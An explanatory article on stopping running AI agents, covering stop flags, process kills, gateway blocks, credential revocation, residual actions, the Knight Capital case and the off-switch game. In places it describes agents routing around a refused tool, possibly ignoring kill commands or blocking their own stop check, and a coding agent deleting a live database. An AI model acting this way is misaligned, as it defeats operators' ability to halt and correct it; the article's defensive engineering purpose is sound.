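# Stopping AI Agents at Runtime: The Halt Requirement as an Operational Safety Control

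## What does it mean to stop an AI agent at runtime?

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions over many steps, using tools, accounts and files. This software, called the harness, passes inputs to the model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Runtime is the period when the agent is operating, rather than being built, tested or released. In a runtime stop, commonly called a "kill switch", an operator halts a running agent without releasing a new version of the software.

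Because an agent's model and harness are separate, a stop has to reach beyond the model. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that a convincing instruction to stop is of little use if the agent can keep using its tools. A person can type "stop" and the model can reply that it has stopped, but whether anything has stopped depends on the harness and the accounts it uses.

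### One agent, step by step

An imaginary company uses an AI agent to read and pay incoming invoices. The agent has tools to open invoice files, look up suppliers in the company's records, and send payment orders to the bank. An employee starts it in the morning and tells it to pay everything due this week.

The harness sends the model a text containing this instruction and a description of the tools. The model then produces output, a step known as inference. That output is only a request for the harness to open the first invoice. The harness opens the file, adds its contents to the text and sends the full text back to the model. On the next pass the model outputs a request for a supplier lookup, and on the one after that, a request for a payment of €4,200. The harness sends the payment order to the bank, receives a confirmation number and adds it to the text, and the model moves on to the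 second invoice. The loop ends when the model returns an answer that contains no tool request.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes it in nearly the same terms in its developer documentation, as does *Agent Loop*, which covers the Strands Agents toolkit for building agents, so the loop is not unique to Codex.

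An agent can run for a long time without anyone watching. Bolin notes that it might make hundreds of tool calls before returning control to the user. In Anthropic's toolkit, the loop repeats without returning control to the surrounding program, and it runs until the model finishes unless the developer sets a limit.

Only the harness communicates with the bank, so something else can intervene between the model's request and its execution. A stop order can arrive at any point in the cycle. If it arrives while the model is still producing its request, and the harness obeys it, no money moves, but if it arrives just after the harness has sent the payment order, the €4,200 still leaves the account. An effect that occurs after someone has ordered a stop is called a residual action.

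### Where the pieces sit

The agent's code is a set of text files in a repository. When the employee starts the agent, the computer loads a copy of the program into memory and runs it. This running copy is called a process. If somebody then corrects the files in the repository, the current process keeps following the old instructions, and only processes started later use the corrected ones.

Configuration means the settings that developers keep apart from the code, such as which model to call, which tools to allow and how much to spend. Many programs read these settings only once, at the start, so changing one may not affect a run already under way. Codex can handle some changes in the middle of a conversation. Bolin explains that when the user changes the permissions, the harness adds a message that describes the new ones to the model. But the Codex sandbox, which restricts what the agent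 can access, applies only to Codex's own command-line tool. Tools from outside suppliers have to enforce their own limits. If the invoice agent worked the same way and its bank connection came from such a supplier, tightening the sandbox would not affect its payments.

Credentials are the keys and tokens the harness uses to show the bank, the supplier database and the model's provider that it is allowed to use their services. Each service checks the credentials itself, so the bank can refuse a withdrawn key no matter what the agent's process is doing. Withdrawing keys (credential revocation) can therefore take effect on a run that nobody has managed to reach directly.

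The model usually runs on its provider's servers. Codex resends the conversation history with every request, and Bolin describes these requests as stateless, meaning that the provider can answer each one without remembering the last. The run therefore exists in the harness's process and in whatever history the harness has saved. That history can remain after the process ends. Anthropic's toolkit lets a developer resume a session with its full context, even on a different machine. So killing the process ends the activity but not necessarily the job, because a person or a scheduling program can resume it from where it stopped.

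### Why a new release is a poor way to stop something

Suppose a fault in the code makes the agent start paying some invoices twice. The ordinary remedy is redeployment, which means changing the code or configuration and releasing it through the normal build and release process. A programmer edits the files, a build system turns them into a runnable package, and automated tests check the package. Often a colleague has to approve the change. The release system then copies the package to the machines where the agent runs, shuts down the old processes and starts new ones. The steps before this restart don't affect the running agent, so it can keep paying invoices twice while they are carried out.

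Everything before the restart costs time. At three payments a minute, a release that takes half an hour lets out another ninety payments.

A new release is also an uncertain way to stop an agent. Somebody has to find the fault before fixing it, and in the first minutes of an incident people are mostly guessing. One failed test can hold up the release. Release systems commonly replace machines a few at a time, so the old version keeps running alongside the new one for a while. Many also let an old process finish its current work before closing it, which is sensible for a web request that lasts a second but can leave a faulty agent running all afternoon. The company still needs the new release to repair the agent, but the repair can wait until the payments have stopped.

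### Six things people call stopping

The word "stop" covers actions with quite different reach. For the invoice agent they come out as follows.

| Action | What it does | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | The run waits, with its history and its place in the list intact | Orders already at the bank |
| Stopping one run | This morning's batch ends | Other runs, and tomorrow's batch |
| Disabling the agent | Nobody can start a new run | Runs already under way, unless the operator ends those too |
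| Disabling one tool | The harness refuses payment orders | The loop itself, and the other tools |
| Shutting down the model for all its users | No agent anywhere gets further output from that model | Actions already in progress, and agents that can switch to another model |
| Rolling back effects | Restores earlier records | The agent, unless somebody has also stopped it |

The third row is easy to get wrong. TechTarget, a trade publication on business technology, gives the example of a support agent that issues refunds outside the company's policy. It suggests disabling the agent, revoking its access to tools, and forcing current sessions into a halted state. Including the last step implies that disabling an agent doesn't always end the runs in progress.

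Disabling a tool blocks one way of doing a task but doesn't cancel the task. When the harness refuses a tool call, the model receives the refusal as another result, and according to Anthropic it then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. An invoice agent without its payment tool might only report the problem, but if it can also send e-mail, it might ask a finance clerk to make the payment by hand.

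Shutting down a model for everybody is a decision for the model's provider, and it also halts the agents of customers who have no problem. Even then, it may not stop every agent. Codex, for example, has a setting that lets users send its requests to any service that accepts the same format, so an agent built like this can continue with a different model.

Rolling back remedies the effects of an agent's actions, and it is in the table only because people tend to mention it together with stopping. TechTarget lists it as a function of a kill switch, meaning the return of databases and files to a known safe state. The company can restore its own ledger this way, but once money has reached a supplier's account, it can only take a compensating action, a further step that offsets the first, such as asking for a refund.

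### The emergency stop in machinery

The idea of a software kill switch comes from the red button on the factory floor, and engineers settled many of these questions for machines long ago. The main international standard is the International Organization for Standardization's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015). It requires that a single human action trigger the emergency stop, that the function always be available, and that it override every other function of the machine without impairing other protections, such as the release of trapped people. The stop must hold until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset must not start the machine. Each button has a defined "span of control", the part of the plant that it halts. The standard also calls for a design that lets a person press the button without first weighing the consequences.

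European Union machinery law also requires stop controls to stop linked equipment if its continued operation may be dangerous. In both texts, the emergency stop is a backup to other safeguards, not a replacement for them.

The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Safety of machinery* (IEC 60204-1, 2016) has a clause on categories of stop, which describe how a machine comes to rest. *Stop Category*, a reference page by the manufacturer wenglor, summarises them. Category 0 cuts power to the moving parts at once, so the machine comes to rest uncontrolled. Category 1 keeps power on until the machine reaches a safe state, then cuts it. Category 2 is a controlled halt with the power left on, and wenglor notes that it may not be used as a stop in the event of danger. Trade sources differ slightly on emergency stops. Control Design, working from the American standard NFPA 79, assigns them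 to category 1, while wenglor allows either 0 or 1. ISO lists the choice of category among the things that make a stop "appropriate", and notes that cutting all power can be wrong because a magnetic chuck, which holds a workpiece in place, may have to stay energised while everything else stops.

The distinction applies fairly well to software. Killing the invoice agent's process mid-step resembles category 0. If this happens after the bank confirms a payment but before the ledger records it, the company has paid an invoice that its own records show as open, and the next run may pay it again. A category 1 stop would let the harness record the current payment, refuse any further ones, and then shut down. A pause resembles category 2 because the process, history and credentials all stay live.

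In other respects an agent differs from a machine, and most of the differences make it harder to stop. The button can cut the power to a machine's moving parts, but an agent's effects lie in other people's systems, which have their own power. A payment order waiting in a bank's queue can still be processed after the agent that sent it has stopped. ISO also tells designers to set the button's span of control by physical layout and by what an operator can see and hear. An agent may have several runs going at once, and some agents start subagents, which are helper agents that work in the background. Somebody has to keep a list of these runs and subagents because an operator at the button can't see them.

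Restarting also differs because software operators commonly install programs to restart terminated processes. Operators must therefore deliberately build a stop that holds until a person resets it.

Unlike an industrial press, an AI agent may respond to a stop by looking for another way to continue. TechTarget claims that an agent able to ignore a kill switch command will do so, but it argues this from logic and doesn't test it. Anthropic's account of refused tool calls supports a milder view, that a model which tries another approach after a refusal is mostly just getting on with its task. On either view, the operator should not rely on the model's cooperation, so TechTarget's advice to keep the switch outside the model's reasoning loop is sound even if its reason is overstated.

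### Four questions

Four narrow questions get more useful answers from an agent's owner than "Can you stop it?", to which almost any owner can truthfully say yes.

The answer to who can stop an agent should name people or roles who have the necessary access while the agent is running. If the invoice agent works through the night and only one engineer can end its process, there may be nobody available to stop it for most of the night.

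Stopping an AI agent may mean stopping one run, all runs, one tool or every use of a credential. The stop should also cover subagents and orders already in a queue.

The useful measure of how quickly an agent stops is stop latency, the time from the first harmful action to the last effect the agent causes. It includes the time people take to notice the problem and decide to stop the agent. Suppose an agent sends the first duplicate payment at 10:00, a clerk notices at 10:12, a manager orders the stop at 10:15, and the process ends within a second. If the bank executes the last queued order at 10:40, the stop latency is forty minutes. The one-second figure covers only the time between the manager's order and the end of the process.

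If stopping an agent requires a new release, the company has a way to repair the agent but no runtime stop. The edit, build, tests and restart add to the time already spent noticing the problem and deciding to stop the agent.

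## How is a running agent stopped?

An operator can interrupt the invoice agent at several points, some inside the harness and others in systems outside the agent. A stop inside the harness can be orderly, but it works only if the harness is working. Stops from outside don't depend on the agent's code, but they tend to be less orderly.

### A stop flag and a cancel order

A stop flag is a value that the operator sets in a small database or configuration service, and that the harness reads before each step. In pseudocode:

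```
function stop_ordered():
    answer = read the flag for this agent and this run
    return (answer is "stop") or (no answer arrived)

repeat until the job is done:
    if stop_ordered(): save state and exit
    reply = call the model with the history so far
    for each tool call in the reply:
        if stop_ordered(): save state and exit
        write the call to the log as "about to run"
        result = run the tool
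        write the result to the log and the history
```

The second check is needed because one model reply can contain several tool calls. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of harness design decisions, lists checking once per step and checking before every call as options. If a reply contains ten payment orders and the operator sets the flag after the first is sent, a harness that checks once per step still sends the other nine.

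The flag should be stored where the agent's own tools can't write to it. Because the harness checks the flag, the stop doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, whereas a stop order that the operator sends as text does. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tests this weaker, text-based stop. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini carry out a server health check and receive a halt notice after their first or second command. The experiment measures whether they issue any more commands after the notice.

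A flag does not stop a tool call that has already started, and a harness stuck in such a call never reaches the next check. The flag also depends entirely on the agent's own code, which is easy to get wrong. Joshi built a desktop harness called Crewroom and scored it against the catalogue's checklist. A test confirmed that no new tool call or model request began after a stop, but Crewroom still failed the item on stopping, which has other requirements.

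Pausing an agent requires more runtime support than stopping it outright. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a pause as an interruption in which the runtime captures the agent's state and issues a token for resuming it. The definition also allows the agent to resume after a timeout without a human decision. That may be convenient when an approval is slow, but it's wrong for an emergency.

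A pause can also stop less of the agent than an operator would expect. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents. One test ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, each of which paused for a person's approval. The pause held back the branch that needed approval and the actions due in later steps, but all 577 other actions scheduled in the same step as that branch went ahead.

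To stop a tool call that has already started, the harness has to cancel it, and whether this works depends on how the tool is written. Khan tried to cancel tools while they were running and recorded whether their effects still occurred. In all five Python frameworks, a tool on a worker thread (a separate line of execution within the program) completed its action after the caller had seen the run as cancelled. The same tool written as a coroutine (a function that hands back control at set points) stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tried it. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even a tool written in that style kept running.

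Temporal, an engine that records long-running work so that it can survive a crash, has a similar limit, described in its documentation. A running task receives a cancellation only through heartbeats, the signals it sends to report that it is still running. In Khan's test, a blocking task completed its action after the cancellation when it sent no heartbeats, but not when it sent them.

Khan wrote these small programs to expose the fault, so they show that it exists but not how often it happens in production. Khan rates it less severe than the leak during a pause, because a cancelled run normally lets through only the one action in flight. For the invoice agent, that could still be a €4,200 payment made after the operator's screen reads "cancelled".

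### Ending the process

An operator who doesn't trust the harness can have the operating system end its process. An ordinary termination signal gives the harness time to save its work, but the harness can ignore the signal. A forced kill ends the process without running any more of the harness's code, so the harness can't block it or record what it was doing.

Harnesses often run tools as child processes, which can keep running after the parent process ends. Joshi's entry on stopping therefore covers killing the whole process group, meaning the parent and the processes the operating system has grouped with it. Joshi also describes a worse case, in which the harness discards an incomplete reply from the model but a command from that reply keeps running under an identifier the model never received.

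To stop an agent by killing its processes, someone has to know which machine each process is running on. Killing the processes also does not stop any work that the agent has already handed to another system.

### Blocking tools at a gateway

A gateway is a server that an agent's tool calls pass through on their way to other services. An operator can block a tool there even if the harness isn't responding to any commands.

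*AGENTREL06-BP05 Implement dynamic capability toggling*, part of the design advice for agents from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends gateway switches that disable a single tool without redeploying the agent. It lists having to redeploy as a mistake to avoid. In Amazon's own product, the operator changes a policy that permits or forbids the tool. AWS claims that such changes spread quickly but gives no figure. For finer control within the agent, AWS suggests settings that the agent polls and caches locally, so that it responds to changes within seconds. These settings are another form of stop flag and depend on the agent's code in the same way.

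AWS also asks for a fallback for each disabled tool, such as keyword search in place of semantic search, so that the agent stays useful. That makes sense for a broken search function, but it's riskier when the operator doesn't yet know what is wrong, because the agent keeps working with every tool the operator hasn't blocked.

The security company CrowdStrike launched AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. CrowdStrike's press release says the software stops an agent "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", the endpoint being the computer that runs the agent. DQ Channels, a trade outlet, likewise reports endpoint termination as "planned next". So at launch the product could stop an agent at the gateway, block its relaunch on chosen machines and cut its access to the company network,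 but it could not yet terminate the agent "at its root, where it runs", as the press release promises.

A gateway can block only the traffic that passes through it. Khan built a stricter version called SoundGate. Any action that would change something outside the agent needs its approval. After a cancellation, it blocks any such actions that arrive late, including those from worker threads that the framework couldn't interrupt. In Khan's tests, it blocked every measured failure on all six frameworks and took about a millisecond per write. Khan wrote both the tests and the remedy, and says the result holds only if every route to the outside passes through the gate. For example, SoundGate couldn't stop a payment sent over a direct connection from the invoice agent's server to the bank.

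### Withdrawing credentials

Credential revocation doesn't depend on the agent's code because the services the agent uses refuse its requests. How soon they refuse depends on how the credentials work. An agent commonly proves its identity to an authorization server, receives an access token that is valid for a limited time, and presents the token to each service it uses. Many services check only the token's signature and expiry time, without contacting the server that issued it, so they can keep accepting the token until it expires, even after an administrator has disabled the agent.

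Okta, which sells identity management software, explains this limit on its support page for the kill switch in Okta for AI Agents. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the authorization server by hand. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but its existing ones stay valid until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them. Nothing triggers the switch automatically, though Okta says it plans to add automatic triggers. It advises customers who need a near-real-time response to set up monitoring alerts and keep a manual procedure ready.

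Revoking the agent's own credentials also does not remove access it has through shared ones. If the agent uses an employee's login or a key shared with other programs, the operator must either leave that credential valid or cut off everyone and everything that uses it. A connection that is already open may keep working if the service checked credentials only when the connection began.

### Cutting the network or the model

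Cutting network access stops traffic to every remote service at once, including services nobody knew the agent was using. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued advice on agents in August 2026. According to an opinion piece in Gulf News, the NCSC says that ending an agent's own processes may not be enough, and that emergency controls may also need to restrict its network access and cut its connection to the infrastructure running its model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC also recommends denying connections by default where possible and separating the agent's execution from inference. That preparation makes an emergency cut easier, because operators can close a short list of permitted connections instead of tracing unknown ones.

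An agent can still act on its own machine after its network access is cut. DIGIT describes the NCSC's four levels of network restriction, the highest of which combines no external access with a locally hosted model. An agent set up this way can do little harm outside its machine, but cutting the network won't stop it, so somebody still needs a way to end its process or switch off the machine. For an agent that needs outside services, like the invoice agent, a cut also blocks confirmations from the bank. Somebody then has to check with the bank directly to confirm the status of orders already sent.

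Stopping inference leaves the harness with no new tool calls to carry out. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, takes this approach in its Agent Kill Switch. The switch blocks an agent at every model proxy (a server that relays traffic between agents and models), and neighbouring agents refuse its requests. An operator can stop a single request, a session, one agent instance or an entire tenant (one customer's share of the system). MuleSoft claims that the agent also can't get around the block through other proxy routes or automatic retries. These details come from MuleSoft itself, and the block can work only on traffic that MuleSoft's proxies control.

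Such a block does not depend on the agent's code, but it does not stop work that no longer needs the model. The model's last reply may contain tool calls that the harness has yet to run. If a coding agent has written and started a script to rename 50,000 files, the script will finish without further inference.

For the invoice agent, the operator could sensibly start by blocking payment orders at the gateway, because that works whatever state the harness is in. The operator could then set the stop flag and give the harness perhaps thirty seconds to save its records before ending the process and revoking the tokens. Revoking the tokens first might prevent the harness from checking the status of its last order with the bank. If the operator suspects that an attacker controls the agent, the grace period is probably a bad idea.

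Technical kill switches seem to have played a small part in stopping AI systems so far. *The Law of Stop* (2026) examined 1,213 recorded incidents and found stops in 241 of them. It sorted these stops into five mechanisms, and technical kill switches were the least common.

### Work that outlives the agent

In many systems the harness adds each action to a queue as a job, and separate worker programs perform the jobs. Suppose the invoice agent has queued 400 payments by the time somebody notices a fault. Ending the agent does not stop these payments, so the operator also has to pause the workers or hold the queue. Deleting the jobs would be a mistake, since some of the payments are probably legitimate and the faulty ones are evidence. Labeling every job with the identifier of the run that created it helps, because workers can then check that run's stop flag before making each payment.

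Automatic restarts can also bring a stopped agent back. An operator who kills the process without first stopping the program that restarts it may have to kill it several times, and a scheduler may launch the next batch the following morning. A stop flag helps as long as it stays set, because a restarted harness checks it before its first step and exits. CrowdStrike's rule against relaunching applies to a chosen machine or group of machines, so it presumably wouldn't block a copy that starts elsewhere.

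A sub-agent has its own loop, and often its own process and credentials. If the invoice agent starts a sub-agent to email suppliers about missing purchase orders, the sub-agent can keep sending emails after the invoice agent has stopped. Killing the invoice agent's process group won't stop the sub-agent if it runs on another machine.

To stop a parent agent and its helpers at once, the harness can give each helper the parent's run identifier and make it check the parent's flag as well as its own. Tokens issued to helpers should be traceable to the same run, so that an administrator can find and revoke them together. The harness also needs to record each helper before giving it any work, because a crash between assigning the work and writing the record would leave a helper that there is no record of.

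AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance* recommends a registry of agents, with their owners, capabilities and dependencies, that staff can use in an emergency. It also recommends an emergency switch that revokes an agent's permissions and halts its operations, and warns against leaving retired agents running with active permissions. People can't update a registry by hand fast enough to track helper agents that exist for forty seconds, so the harness has to make those entries itself. AWS also recommends analyzing dependencies before removing an agent, so that the removal doesn't break other systems. The company needs to do this analysis before an emergency, because doing it during the incident would delay the stop.

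### When the flag store doesn't answer

A harness that checks a flag needs a rule for when it can't read the flag. A harness that fails open keeps the agent running, while one that fails closed, like the pseudocode above, stops it.

Failing open keeps the business running through a minor fault, but the stop may not work when the operator most needs it. Network trouble that makes an agent misbehave can also cut it off from the flag store. An attacker, or an agent with broad enough access, could disable the stop by blocking the connection. Failing closed avoids this, but if many agents share one flag store, an outage there halts all of them. Repeated false stops will tempt somebody to remove the check.

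The right choice depends on how much harm a halt would do. Delaying supplier payments for an hour is usually harmless, so the invoice agent should fail closed. Halting an agent that adjusts cooling in a server room could itself cause damage, so that agent may need a simple backup controller before a fail-closed rule makes sense.

A compromise is to let the harness continue for a limited time, say sixty seconds, after it last read "run", and then require it to stop. Brief faults don't interrupt the agent, and an agent that has lost contact stops within about a minute, apart from any call in progress. The local cache that AWS recommends can work like this if the developer sets an expiry time. Without one, the agent could keep using an old "run" value for as long as the store is unreachable. The company can also set the rule separately for each tool, so that invoice lookups continue on the cached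 value while payments need a fresh one.

### How many actions get through

A rough formula estimates how much an agent does before a stop is complete:

**expected actions = action rate × (detection + decision + propagation + drain time)**

Stop latency is the sum of four periods. Detection time runs from the first harmful action until somebody notices it. Decision time runs from then until that person, or somebody with the authority, orders the stop. Propagation time is how long the order takes to reach the point that enforces it. Drain time is how long any remaining work takes to finish after that.

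The figures below are invented. The agent performs 0.5 actions a second, and all times are in seconds.

| Case | Detection | Decision | Propagation | Drain | Expected actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop flag | 300 | 120 | 5 | 30 | about 228 |
| Redeployment in place of the flag | 300 | 120 | 1,200 | 30 | 825 |
| Stop flag with faster detection | 30 | 120 | 5 | 30 | about 93 |
| Stop that relies on a token expiring | 300 | 120 | 5 | 3,600 | about 2,013 |

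A redeployment that takes twenty minutes allows almost 600 more actions than a five-second flag. Once the company has the flag, however, making it faster achieves very little. Of the 228 actions in the first case, 150 happen before anyone notices the problem and 60 while people decide what to do. Only two or three happen during the five seconds the flag takes to work, so an instant one would prevent only those, while cutting detection to thirty seconds would prevent 135. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga made much the same point about CrowdStrike's product in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, saying that the hard part is knowing which agent to stop in time. Detection took far longer than five minutes in some real incidents.

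In the last case in the table, the administrator disables the agent's identity, but the agent's current token is valid for another hour and its process is still running. If the services accept the token until it expires, the drain time is 3,600 seconds. Okta describes this gap. An administrator can close it by revoking the existing tokens, provided that the services check for revocation. Ending the process also closes it, unless a helper or worker holds a copy of the token.

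People can shorten the decision time by agreeing on a rule in advance. According to Gulf News, OpenAI says that after its most severe monitoring alerts, the relevant activity should pause unless responders establish within thirty minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Such a rule limits the decision time, but at half an action a second, an agent would still take 900 actions in those thirty minutes. An automatic trigger, or circuit breaker, removes the human decision but causes some false stops. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* mentions a product from Trust3 AI that can stop an agent when its security score falls below a set threshold. MuleSoft argues that making an agent easy to restore also makes operators quicker to stop it, because they can reverse a mistake in seconds. This seems plausible for an agent that answers questions,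 but less so for one in the middle of a payment.

The formula assumes a steady rate, but real agents often don't have one. Running twelve copies of the agent multiplies the rate by twelve. A queue can empty faster than the agent filled it, so it's better to count the jobs in a backlog directly. For example, 400 queued payments are 400 possible residual actions. Averages can also hide the worst cases. If staff notice a fault within a minute nine times out of ten but take two hours the tenth time, the average detection time is about thirteen minutes, but the tenth incident lets through 3,600 actions before anyone notices.

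### The payment that has already gone

A payment order that the harness sent just before the stop may still go through, and Gulf News uses the same case to show the limits of a stop. The company's next step depends on how far the order got, so the records have to survive the stop. In the pseudocode, the harness writes each call to the log before running it. Joshi requires this for any action with outside effects. If the staff find an entry marked "about to run" with no result after the stop, they know to ask the bank about that payment. If the harness logged only completed payments, the log would have no entry for this one.

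If the order never reached the bank, the company can pay the invoice later. If the bank is still holding it, the company may be able to cancel it. Once the money has reached the supplier, the company can only take a compensating action, such as requesting a refund or deducting the amount from the next invoice. Either needs the supplier's cooperation and can fail. A person should decide which action to take, since an agent that has just paid the wrong invoices is a poor choice to issue the corrections. Some effects have no good compensating action. For example, a follow-up message can correct a wrong e-mail, but it can't undo the recipient's having read the first one.

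Restarting an agent can also make it pay twice. Khan found that LangGraph, in both its Python and JavaScript versions, resumes a paused step from the beginning, so an action performed before the pause happens again. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK avoided this in the same test by recording completed work. A common protection is to give each payment a unique reference that stays the same on every attempt. If the bank checks the reference, it recognises the second order as a repeat and doesn't pay again. SoundGate applies a similar check at the gate.

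A saved state can also be out of date. MuleSoft says its restore function returns an agent to the exact state it held before the freeze, "without manual data repair". That state could be wrong for the invoice agent, because the bank may have completed or rejected orders in the meantime. Before restarting the agent, staff need to compare its log with the bank's records, resolve every payment whose outcome is unknown, and check what is still queued or scheduled.

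## Why treat the ability to stop an agent as a core safety control?

The argument for a runtime stop has four steps:

1. Testing before release can't rule out every failure.
2. A running agent acts faster than people can review what it does.
3. The harm from a fault grows for as long as the agent keeps running.
4. So operators need a way to halt the agent without first finding and repairing the fault.

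The first three are claims of fact, and they aren't equally true of every agent.

### How far the premises hold

Suppose the company tests the invoice agent on 3,000 invoices and sees no errors. By a statistical rule of thumb, which divides three by the number of error-free tests, the company can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about one in a thousand. Over 20,000 invoices a year, that still allows up to twenty errors. The estimate also holds only if real invoices resemble the test ones, and an invoice containing an attacker's hidden instructions would not. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written e-mail could expose sensitive data without any action by the user.

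Engineers who build safety-critical software test it, but they also want to understand in detail how each component works. Nobody yet understands a large AI model that well, because its behaviour comes from training and not from a written design. The claim about testing is therefore sound, but it supports narrowing an agent's permissions just as well as it supports being able to stop the agent.

The claim about speed depends on how the company sets the agent up. If the agent makes three payments a minute and a clerk takes two minutes to check each one, the company would need six clerks to keep pace. An approval gate, where the agent waits for a person's consent, solves this by slowing the agent to the clerk's speed, as long as the clerk checks each payment. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Amazon security executive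 Brandwine calls people "not terribly consistent" and compares them to emergency-room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but then see weeks of false alarms. Qi and colleagues likewise describe oversight of agents as increasingly intermittent. Inattention also weakens the ability to stop an agent, because people who have stopped watching it will be slow to intervene.

When an agent repeats a fault, such as paying invoices twice, the harm grows the longer it runs. The harm can grow even faster if, as Qi and colleagues warn, a small early error leads to more serious actions later in the run. But some harm happens all at once. NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes guidance on managing the accounts that software uses, lists a 2025 case in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. Halting an agent after such a deletion doesn't restore the data.

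Even if all three claims are true, the conclusion doesn't follow if engineers can reliably fix a fault within a minute or two. The argument also depends on diagnosis being slow or unreliable while the system is running. This happened in an unusually well-documented case from 2012, which involved ordinary trading software, not an AI agent.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from Knight's other systems and sent one or more smaller "child" orders to the market to fill each one. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) case. Knight consented to it without admitting or denying the findings.

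The fault had been on Knight's servers for years. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code in the router. A counter signaled when a parent order was full, so that Power Peg would stop sending child orders. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the parent order was full.

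In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange retail-order programme due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

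The first signs of trouble were 97 e-mails that an internal system sent to Knight staff before the market opened on 1 August, starting at about 8:01 a.m. They mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag activated Power Peg, and the server sent child orders continuously, regardless of how many shares Knight had already bought or sold.

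In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume while the price moved by over ten per cent. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

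At the open, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an internal account with a $2 million limit. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders, and the monitoring tool neither displayed the limits nor sent automatic alerts about the firm's exposure. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly trace them. Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned, and the router kept trading while the technology team searched for the fault.

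One of the team's attempted repairs made matters worse. The trouble had begun on the day the new code went into use, and undoing a recent release is a common first response to a fault, so they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. But Power Peg was still present on those servers, and incoming orders now activated it there too.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. The SEC doesn't give losses by the minute, so the saving from an earlier halt can only be guessed, but it would probably have been very large. Nobody needed to know what Power Peg was to disconnect the router, because the position in the account was reason enough. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight had automatic shutdowns elsewhere, for some strategies of one trading group, that triggered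 when profit-and-loss limits were exceeded.

The Knight case shows that competent people can misdiagnose a running system, and that the repair can then spread the fault. It can't show how often diagnosis fails, because it is only one case, and faults that engineers diagnose correctly within two minutes don't end in an SEC order.

### What trading regulators require

Knight had broken the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. These brokers must have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous or duplicate orders, and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. They must review those controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, Knight agreed to pay $12 million.

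These limits are more like circuit breakers than a button, because they act on orders before the orders leave the firm, without waiting for a person. The rule sets a general duty to manage risk, from which the SEC derived the need for guidance on disconnecting.

Under the European Union's rules on algorithmic trading (Delegated Regulation 2017/589), an investment firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it uses. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". The requirement covers orders that the trading program has already sent. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. The equivalent for the invoice agent would be a way to cancel every payment still waiting at the bank, with a record of which run sent it.

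A trading firm can contain a malfunction more easily than the operator of a general agent can. The firm's orders have a standard format and leave through a few known connections, and it can measure its exposure in money. An agent with e-mail, a web browser and a database has no single quantity to limit. Trading venues also routinely accept cancellations, but an operator cannot cancel an e-mail that a customer has read. Power Peg repeated one mistake, whereas an agent may vary its actions from one step to the next, so a limit on one kind of action can miss the others.

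Trading losses are harder to contain than the invoice agent's duplicate payments, which stay the same size after a halt. Halting SMARS would have stopped new orders but left Knight holding whatever it had already bought, at prices that moved by the minute.

### What a stop option is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a way to value the ability to stop an agent. It models a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act immediately without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0.

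If the robot decides alone, the best it can do is act when the average outcome is positive and switch off otherwise, which is worth max(E[U], 0), where E means the expected value. If it waits for a person who knows U and chooses rationally, the good actions go ahead and the bad ones don't, which is worth E[max(U, 0)]. That can never be lower:

**E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)**

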